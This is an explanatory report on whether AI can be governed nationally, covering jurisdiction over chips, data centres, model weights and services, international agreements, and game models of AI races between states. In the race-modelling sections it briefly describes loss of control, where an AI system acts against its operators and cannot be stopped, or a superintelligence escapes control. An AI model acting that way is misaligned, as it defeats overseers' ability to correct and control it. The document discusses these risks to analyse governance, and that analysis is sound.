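# Whether AI Can Be Governed Country by Country

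## What a state can control in AI, and what crosses its borders

Governments write most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) for their own territory. These rules cover which systems a firm may sell, what tests it must run first, and who pays when something goes wrong. The chips, firms and models concerned usually span several territories, and governments disagree about how to deal with that. On 2 September 2026 ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies, agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which call on members to "preserve national sovereignty". Three months later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on one line, that humans always keep control of AI systems. Burnham wants the G20 to settle this in a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line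 in the sand* (2026).

A government can hold both positions, wanting freedom to write its own rules and also wanting a few rules to bind everybody else. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 members had agreed to the September text, IANS (2026) reported, and Britain is a member.

A country's governance regime for AI consists of the rules, institutions and enforcement powers that apply there, and a group of states can also share a regime. The regime acts on the national AI ecosystem, which is made up of chips, data centres, developers, models, users and the policies that support them. Governing it is difficult because large parts of almost every ecosystem are abroad, sometimes under a rival's control.

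### Legal power and physical control

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over persons, things and conduct. It usually ends at the border, but international law recognises more than one basis for it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two that bear on data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A rule has extraterritorial reach if it applies to conduct or firms outside the state's territory.

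Several states can therefore have valid legal claims on the same machine, but a state with a valid claim may still be unable to enforce it. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government's ability to compel anyone depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, treats state control as requiring both will and ability. The private sector is as free under a state that wants control but lacks the means as it is under one that has the means but has credibly promised not to use them.

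### One model, from chip to user

A Canadian company develops Heron, a hypothetical model, on American-designed chips in a Malaysian data centre. An American cloud company runs the data centre, and people in Kenya use the model.

The chip begins as a set of design files. The United States has jurisdiction over the design firm and can restrict whom it sells to. It cannot stop a stolen design from crossing borders, but a thief would still need one of the very few factories that could make the chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relies on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Taiwan can therefore block shipments of chips, and the Netherlands can block exports of the machines.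 The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. It kept that rule in force worldwide when it revised its controls in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. At this stage, Canada, Malaysia and Kenya can only refuse to let the finished chips in.

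*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and concludes that full national control is infeasible for almost any country. Even the United States and China lack fully integrated ecosystems. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all stand to gain from open markets, and all donate to the Brookings Institution, which helped produce the study. But the chip supply chain alone is enough to support that conclusion.

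The next step, training, is the easiest for a state to see. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached at the time, takes a great deal of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Lawmakers often use that number as a threshold. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A leading chip of that time performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If each chip averages 40% of that rate during training, 20,000 chips need about 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or nearly five months, to reach the threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that a cluster of that size draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. The cluster occupies a large industrial building, which requires applications for permits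 and a power supply.

Owners also cannot easily put computing hardware somewhere else. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) stresses that power, cooling and network delay tie computing to particular places. Chips are also easy to withhold, because whoever holds them can disconnect a customer and only one customer can use a chip at a time.

An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. Finding a data centre also does not reveal which model runs inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises current policy instruments for assuming, without demonstrating, that hardware controls are technically feasible.

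Three states can intervene in Heron's training run. Malaysia can send police into the building or cut the power. The United States can order the American operator to close the customer's account, and can punish the operator at home if it refuses. Canada can order the developer to stop and can prosecute its directors, but it cannot enter the building in Malaysia.

Heron's situation is common. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which accounted for 5% of the total value. These estimates are rough because they use investment value as a proxy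 for computing capacity, public information on Chinese projects is thin, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Still, a government that builds a data centre at home for the sake of sovereignty may find that the company running it also answers to the US government.

Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that the model has learned, and Heron's weights fit on a handful of drives. While the only copy is in Malaysia, the same three states can lock it away or forbid its transfer. Each additional copy weakens their control, and an employee or a foreign intelligence service may make one without anybody noticing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates computing hardware high on how easily a state can detect it, measure it and keep people from using it. It rates trained models low on the first two and medium on the third.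 It also cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. In January 2025, the United States created an export category for the weights of certain AI models. It announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

Suppose the Canadian company now publishes Heron's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Canada could have forbidden publication beforehand, but no state can recall the copies afterward. Kenya has jurisdiction over a Kenyan who downloads one, but running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so the police would have to know where to look.

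If that user has Heron write malicious code, and the code shuts down a hospital in Portugal, the result is cross-border harm, meaning damage to people in a country other than the one whose rules governed the AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues from cases like this that, for the most severe risks, states need to regulate the development of AI as well as its use, while the model is still in a building that somebody can inspect. Rules on use will miss many users, because copies are hard to find, and one small use can do damage far beyond the place where it happens, as with a computer virus or the design of a pathogen. The argument is persuasive for models that need such a building, but it barely applies to a small model that someone can train with modest equipment. Portugal would also still have no power over a building in Malaysia.

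The company might instead keep the weights and sell Heron as an online service. States that can enforce orders against the provider then regain control over access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for every user, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and on the company's own staff, and Anthropic cut off Americans too, to be sure of complying. The government lifted the order after less than three weeks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this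 kind.

So a provider's home state can switch off a service worldwide, quickly if not precisely. Kenya cannot do this to Heron. It can fine the company, though collecting the money is hard if the company has no assets there, and it can tell Kenyan internet providers to block the site, though determined users will get round the block. It can also act through its existing regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that a quarter of the instruments in its sample govern a single sector, such as finance. A financial supervisor can use its existing powers over banks to impose an AI duty on them without new legislation. But it has no powers over anyone it does not license, and its rules may never apply to an AI failure that causes no suspicious transaction, data breach or outage.

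Remote access also weakens border checks, because a company that cannot import chips can rent them in a third country and send only data across the border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as the reason for its November rule on data centres abroad (BIS, 2026).

### Treaties, declarations and standards

When states coordinate, what each government can demand of the others depends on the form of their agreement. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its members under international law. An act can breach a treaty even if the member's own law permits it, and the other members may then retaliate within legal limits or use any inspectors or tribunal the treaty provides.

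A political declaration records what governments intend but creates no legal duty. Examples include the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of frontier models, and the Carolina Principles, whose lists of policies begin with "We aim to". A government can decline to sign with few consequences. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, for example, that the United States and Britain did not sign the declaration from the 2025 Paris summit.

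A technical standard is a specification for how to do something, such as counting training compute or testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Experts from firms, governments and universities write most standards, and nobody has to follow one until a law or a contract requires it.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* distinguishes a national rule's binding force from its practical effect. A statute can create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it works, while voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail but carry no penalty. The same distinction applies between states, where a treaty with vague duties may change less than a standard that every seller must meet in a large market.

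### Three possible arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to have only separate national regimes, with each state writing its own law, enforcing it at home and using whatever extraterritorial reach it has. There is a serious case for this. Governments pursue broadly the same aims in AI, as CERRE found, but rank them differently, and a national law lets voters change the ranking. Tanner and colleagues count fit with local language, law and norms among the sound reasons for wanting domestic control. Many harms also occur within one country. If a Kenyan employer uses a biased hiring tool, a Kenyan court can deal with the employer, wherever the model came from.

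Under an agreed minimum, states promise to include certain rules in their national regimes, such as safety tests before anyone releases a frontier model, and decide everything else themselves. The promise is worth little without verification, the means by which one party checks another's compliance. The party whose computing is examined is the prover and the party that examines it is the verifier; under a mutual agreement, each state is both. A verifier can visit declared facilities, which are the data centres a state has reported, but it must also consider that the state may have hidden others, known as undeclared facilities.

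The most ambitious arrangement is an international body with its own powers, such as the right to inspect data centres or license large training runs. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites within limits that states accept in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the common objections: the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, AI develops faster than institutions respond, and governments don't share a sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Some scholars instead expect a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions.

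States could also combine these arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with domestic regulation and adds an international AI agency, an agreement on secure chips and a joint American and allied project to build frontier models, each meant to reinforce the others. The joint project differs from the other parts because it can coordinate the allies but does not bind the rival outside the alliance.

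### What counts as effective

An effective arrangement has to meet three conditions: people obey the rules at home, harm from abroad stays limited, and no state is put at a disadvantage for being cautious. Suppose Canada requires six months of safety testing before a company releases a model like Heron. The rule works at home if Canadian developers run the tests and the regulator can catch any that don't. A single state can manage much of that, more easily if the training happens in its territory.

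Canada's rule does not protect against harm from abroad, because Canadians, or people attacking them, can download an untested rival model the day it appears. The agreed minimum and the international body can help most with this kind of harm, provided that the country where the rival's developer works takes part.

The penalty for caution is the harm to Canada if customers leave Heron for the rival during those six months, or if the developer moves to a country that requires no tests. Such a move is an example of regulatory arbitrage, which means shifting an activity to a place with weaker rules to avoid stronger ones. This penalty is the hardest of the three to measure, because a firm that threatens to leave may be bluffing, and a firm that does leave may have moved for cheaper electricity.

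An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. Anthropic obeyed the June order immediately, and the order took effect everywhere, but the company could not sell its best models for nearly three weeks while competitors in other countries kept selling theirs.

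## Theory: when separate national rules are enough

Suppose Canada is considering requiring safety tests for Heron that would cost the developer and its Canadian customers $10 million. The tests would prevent $4 million of expected harm in Canada and $30 million in other countries. A government that answers only to Canadians has no reason to require them, even though they would make the world $24 million better off.

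Let c be the cost of a precaution, h the harm it prevents at home and x the harm it prevents abroad. A government acting alone requires the precaution if h > c. The precaution is worthwhile for all countries together if h + x > c. A government acting alone therefore fails to require a worthwhile precaution when h < c < h + x. Economists call x an externality, an effect on people who have no part in the decision.

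If x is zero, the gap closes and the economic argument favours national rules. Countries differ in how much risk they will accept for a cheaper or better product, so a single world rule would be too strict for some and too lax for others. If x is large, other countries have reason to offer Canada something in return for the tests, such as tests of their own, and an international agreement is one way to make that trade.

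### Sorting harms by who bears them

For the Kenyan employer's biased hiring tool, x is close to zero because the same government answers to both the employer and most of the applicants.

Unsafe medical software is largely a domestic problem, because a health regulator can refuse to license it and punish hospitals that use it anyway. Licensing can therefore stay national, but countries gain from sharing reports of failures. If a hospital in Norway discovers that the software misreads scans, its report could protect patients in Chile.

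Cyberattack tools are the opposite case. If Heron's code shuts down a hospital in Portugal, Canada bears little of the damage, so h is small and x is large. Portugal can still act alone, for example by requiring hospitals to fix known weaknesses in their systems.

Pathogen design is a different problem because an outbreak could well reach the developer's own country, which gives its government a selfish reason to demand tests. But those tests achieve little if a model with the same abilities is available from a less careful country, so everyone's safety depends on the laxest state that has a capable developer. The same is true of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Governments also disagree about how likely loss of control is, and one that puts the chance near zero will see no reason to take precautions.

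Courts could in principle fill some of these gaps. If victims abroad could sue a developer and collect, the developer would have to take harm abroad into account, even without a treaty on testing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI supply chains routinely produce cross-border harm, and that scholars and institutions have barely worked out who should compensate whom. Even a good liability system would work poorly for a pandemic, since no developer could pay for the damage.

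### The regulatory game

Companies adapt to rules, and governments then adapt to the companies. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes this as a three-step game, starting with a single country.

A government first decides whether a technology harms its citizens enough to justify a rule. If so, it normally regulates conduct within its own borders, because it has police and regulators there, domestic rules are enough for most conduct, and enforcing a law abroad is expensive.

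In step two, companies comply with the rule, leave the market, or use regulatory arbitrage to evade the rule while still serving customers in the country that made it. Arbitrage is hard for a carmaker, because customs officers can seize cars at the port, but a digital service can do it. For example, Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence in copyright law. It could then offer the service to Europeans without being liable for the scanning under European copyright law.

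In step three, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad. The US Congress extended its law in 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act requires American companies to hand over data covered by a warrant, wherever they store it. Companies can foresee this response, which is partly why Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare.

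When several governments regulate, a company can reward a country for having lax rules. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports by offering technology companies low taxes and light regulation, while some of the downsides fell on other EU countries. Governments can respond by extending their own laws beyond their borders, but if many do so, one product may have to satisfy several conflicting laws. The company then pays for more legal advice and builds more versions, each serving fewer people. Lancieri and colleagues treat these effects as a loss of economies of scale.

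The result depends mainly on how far governments disagree and how much scale matters to the companies. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What produces it | Effect on welfare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion to avoid retaliation | Good: countries keep their own rules and lose little scale | Consumer protection |
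| Harmonisation | Separate versions are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Mostly good, if states join willingly and know what they are agreeing to | Merger review |
| One regime imposes its rules on others (the "Brussels effect") | A large market sets a strict rule, companies prefer to make one version, and other governments don't insist on laxer rules | Uncertain: scale survives, but countries lose rules that suit them | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after an EU rule |
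| Closed blocs | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Uncertain: countries gain control but may get worse or dearer products | Google and Meta leaving China |

Lancieri and colleagues expect a good deal of fragmentation in AI governance, with some cooperation within blocs of friendly countries. Governments now see leadership in AI as a matter of national security, so they will sacrifice some scale to keep control. Lancieri and colleagues also assume that the chip shortage will ease and data will become the main bottleneck. The American chip controls of November 2026 suggest that chips still matter greatly, but this hardly weakens the forecast, since a government can use chips as well as data to exclude a rival.

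*Digital Disintegration* (2025) instead attributes the split to states trying to confront the power of a few private AI companies. Lancieri and colleagues think Europe and the United States might align their rules to isolate China. But if private power is the real cause of the split, Europe has reason to keep its distance from American companies even while the governments are allies, and a shared safety standard would not remove that reason.

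The game also leaves out much of the harm that matters most here. Lancieri and colleagues write in their ProMarket summary that when a company withdraws from a market, the country's citizens are protected, though they may lose access to the best technology. That is true of a hiring tool but not of the attack on the Portuguese hospital, because the attacker in Kenya could still use Heron even if it left the Portuguese market. The favourable verdict on many local regimes therefore applies to harms that reach people through products sold in their own country. Lancieri and colleagues do allow that countries might broadly harmonise their rules if they agreed that AI threatened humanity, as they did with nuclear weapons.

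### One central body or many

Where states do need to cooperate, they can give the work to one institution or spread it over several. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts overlapping institutions and argues that they suit AI better because no single body could handle all its uses.

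Separate national rules seem to have the advantage of speed. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues take this as a warning about central bodies, but the number of parties and the size of the cut both changed, so it is mostly evidence that large groups are slow. A central body with few members might avoid the delay.

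Patchworks can also be very slow to correct mistakes. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty was working against the aims of other environmental treaties, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on a remedy. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only in a crisis. If so, it would help to have a design ready beforehand, whether for one body or several.

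Both sides are right about expertise, but they mean different kinds. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organisations must compete for the same scarce specialists in machine learning. The Carnegie Endowment stresses knowledge of particular fields, such as the World Health Organization's knowledge of medicine or that of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) about aircraft. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities requires machine learning specialists, so there is a good case for pooling them, but deciding how a hospital should use the model requires people who know hospitals.

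When there are many bodies, a state can also forum shop, taking an issue to whichever institution will give it the answer it wants. Rich countries moved the question of intellectual property in trade from a UN trade conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when talks stalled, and this led to the Ottawa Treaty, which banned the weapons. Cihon and colleagues conclude that forum shopping can help or hurt, and that powerful states are best at it.

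Since then, the United States and China have each founded a forum. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China established with 29 countries in July 2026. American officials have reportedly warned countries that sign the US government's AI Opportunity Statement to choose one side. If the warning works, smaller countries will lose the freedom to use more than one forum, which is the main advantage of having several. The Carnegie Endowment feared a similar outcome from a regime complex, with rivals setting up competing bodies and neglecting shared problems.

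A single body would be cheaper for small countries and civil society groups, because each extra institution requires more travel, reports and staff. Getting the most powerful states to join is harder. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues infer that a central body will probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

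ICAO comes close to having both. It has 193 member states, audits how they apply its safety standards and can suspend a state's vote. Members are also expected to close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules, which creates a strong incentive to stay in the system. Some proposals to certify whole jurisdictions for AI would use market access in a similar way. It is less clear that this would work for AI, since people can copy a model across borders without anyone's permission.

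Joining also does not guarantee influence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) argues that developed countries dominate the discussion, which raises the cost of compliance for latecomers. It proposes hearings before decisions and regular reviews of each country's record, partly modeled on the WTO.

States can also mix the two designs. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, raises the possibility of a small central institution that coordinates many others. Cihon and colleagues would wait before centralising, and meanwhile watch whether existing bodies contradict each other, work together and take on neglected problems. They think a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace.

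### The case for accepting fragmentation

*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, goes further and treats incompatible national rules as a fact to work with. It argues that AI's effects on people depend on where they encounter it, such as in a bank's credit decisions or a city's investment priorities, and that the people who run those systems will do more of the governing than any summit. The claim covers AI adoption and explicitly excludes infrastructure such as chips and data centres.

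The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), from Cambridge, argues that different rules can do the same job. For example, the EU uses legal duties to reduce bias, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. The Cambridge researchers analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found shared priorities behind the different approaches. However, the documents record what institutions intend, and a voluntary standard may reduce bias much less than a law does.

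Variety may also be useful. Governments can learn from each other's experiments. Chatham House notes that a market with more suppliers gives any one country or company less leverage and reduces groupthink in the industry. Small countries may not be able to take advantage of this. CERRE warns that a standalone policy can be unrealistic for a country that depends on foreign AI suppliers, because those suppliers may decide its market is not worth the trouble.

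Critics of separate national rules often begin with the cost to business. Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital policy, counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year. They found that governments agree on principles but carry them out differently, and they fear that companies will abandon whole markets. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) also cites uncertainty about liability and pressure to store data locally.

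These costs are real, but different laws conflict only when one country requires what another forbids. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* describes a hypothetical health algorithm that follows strict European data rules and so breaks American state laws that permit wider collection of biometric data. But a company doesn't break a permissive law by collecting less. The article also cites an estimate that compatible rules could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. That range is too wide to show how much countries should give up to make their rules compatible.

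United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* makes a stronger reply, based on safety. It argues that uncoordinated rules encourage developers to avoid demanding audits by going elsewhere, which puts pressure on every government to ask for less. Defenders of fragmentation can answer that few companies move. That is a good answer for hiring tools, because if 5% of suppliers escape the rules, the other 95% still treat applicants better. But if a model can help design a pathogen, one developer in one lax country may be enough to defeat everyone else's rules. CFR's argument is therefore convincing for most uses of AI but much weaker for the most dangerous models.

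### Choosing what to internationalise

A government still has to decide which tasks belong at which level. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses four criteria: whether effects cross borders, whether companies can escape regulation by moving, whether some states lack the capacity to govern, and whether national systems need to work together. Across nine policy areas, the paper found strong benefits from international work in five: oversight of companies that rent out computing power, labelling where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring and procedures for managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias mitigation. A summary of the same title by a partner, the Centre for Future Generations, recommends handling those four nationally or with less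 international involvement.

Oversight of rented computing is a strong candidate for international coordination on every criterion. A customer in one country can train a dangerous model in another and harm people in a third. If Malaysia requires data centres to check who their customers are, a customer who wants to avoid the check can try Indonesia. Some governments have no staff who could recognise a worrying training run. The large cloud companies also operate in many countries, so a common format for customer checks would save them work and let regulators compare records.

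Bias in hiring tools is a more mixed case. The harm and the employer are in the same country, so the first two criteria barely apply. But countries differ in technical capacity, and a labour inspectorate with few technical staff would benefit from a test that another country had already developed. Suppliers would also like a single audit for all markets, but discrimination laws protect different groups in different countries, so part of the audit has to remain local. It would be enough for countries to share methods and each set its own standard.

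Chip distribution scores low even though only a few countries control the supply. The criteria are meant to identify what gives states an incentive to cooperate, and a country that can withhold chips from a rival may have little incentive to share that power. A low score can therefore mean that states don't want an agreement, even where the world would benefit from one.

### What the theory needs from data

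The case against separate regimes depends partly on how many companies relocate because of safety rules, and theory provides no estimate of that number. The Irish example shows that companies respond to taxes and regulation together. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare similar companies before and after a rule changed.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose Heron's tests still cost $10 million and prevent $4 million of harm in Canada, but the only harm abroad is a possible pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. The tests are worthwhile for the world if they lower the chance of that pandemic by more than six in a million, because that reduction is worth the remaining $6 million. They are a waste of money if they lower it by only one in a million, but worth a hundred times their cost if they lower it by one in a thousand. Experts can reasonably disagree by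 that much, and there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate the number.

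## Game models and exercises: why rival states find agreement hard

Two governments can both want restraint on frontier AI and still fail to achieve it, because each fears that the other will carry on while it waits. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, studies that fear with a simple model. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain itself or to race by taking resources away from safety. The model assumes that one of them will certainly build AGI first.

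### One choice, two games

Suppose the winner gains 10 points and the loser 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6 points. A country that races alone wins 75% of the time, so it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 points, and its rival expects 4. But if either country races, both also lose d points, which represent the added risk of a shared disaster such as a war or loss of control.

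With d = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first in each cell:

| d = 1 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and get 5 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had held back.

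Now let the disaster be worse, with d = 3:

| d = 3 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The United States now prefers to restrain itself if China does, but still prefers to race if China races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

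In this example, racing adds 2 points to a country's expected winnings whatever its rival does. Restraint saves the country d points, but only if the rival also restrains itself. If the country thinks the chance of that is q, it should restrain itself when q × d is more than 2. When d is 1, racing is always better. When d is 3, the country should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance is more than two-thirds, and when d is 20, only if it thinks the chance is more than 10%.

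The two games require different agreements. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so the agreement mainly has to reassure each side that the other is complying, which inspections can do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would cheat even if it were certain that its rival was complying, so the agreement also has to change the payoffs. For example, a certain penalty of 2 points for racing alone would cut the cheat's payoff from 7 to 5, below the 6 it would get from restraint.

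In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is a stag hunt. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would defeat any army. But an AI that strong would also be a mortal danger to the country that built it if it escaped control, and rivals might attack to stop the project. So anyone who thinks the prize is enormous should think the danger is enormous too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, and add that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

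This is a good argument against racing when the rival might also hold back, but it doesn't help a government that no longer expects that. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races.

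One sceptical government is also enough to start a race. If Washington believes that d = 1 and Beijing believes that d = 3, Washington will race, and Beijing's best reply is to race too. By September 2026 fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That suggests both governments take the risk more seriously than before, but not that their estimates of it match.

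Repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. In the game with d = 1, suppose that in every year without AGI each country earns 2 points if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race, while a lone racer earns 3. If a single breach ends cooperation for good, their formula implies that restraint can last while the chance of AGI arriving that year is below 50%. Above that, the expected loss of future cooperation is too small to deter cheating. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse just before it arrives.

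### Racing to the Precipice

Developers can also give up only some safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and most later work starts from its model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the highest score wins.

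The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winning team gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Take two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, and suppose that their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.1. What happens next depends on what they know:

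- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety. Cutting safety slightly would make a team a little more likely to win, but it would also put at risk the half of races that it would have won anyway, and the two effects at best cancel out.
- If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety effort at half that capability. The stronger team wins with s = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.
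- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team must cut its safety until the weaker one couldn't win even by dropping all precautions. That leaves s = 0.4, equal to its lead, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
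|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in this example more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

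This model doesn't show that inspections make a race more dangerous. The information in it is about how good each team is, whereas inspectors check whether a state is keeping a promise, and the model contains no promises. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't use what it learns to respond to a rival's move.

### Models that revise it

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and can see each other's changes. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading AI gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The only equilibrium is a race when that risk is low, the firms hold back without any government telling them to when it is high, and either outcome is possible at levels in between.

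In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, information about rivals makes restraint easier to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Knowing about a rival's progress is dangerous if a team can respond only by cutting corners, but useful if it can respond to a breach by speeding up, as states under an agreement can if they find out in time. The players in the model are profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

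Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. Each state either pauses or races, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas produce a prisoner's dilemma or something like it if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, the game is a stag hunt. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses even if its rival races.

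Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers those thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. If one state is well ahead, it may be content to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Reassurance won't solve this problem, because the laggard isn't afraid of being cheated.

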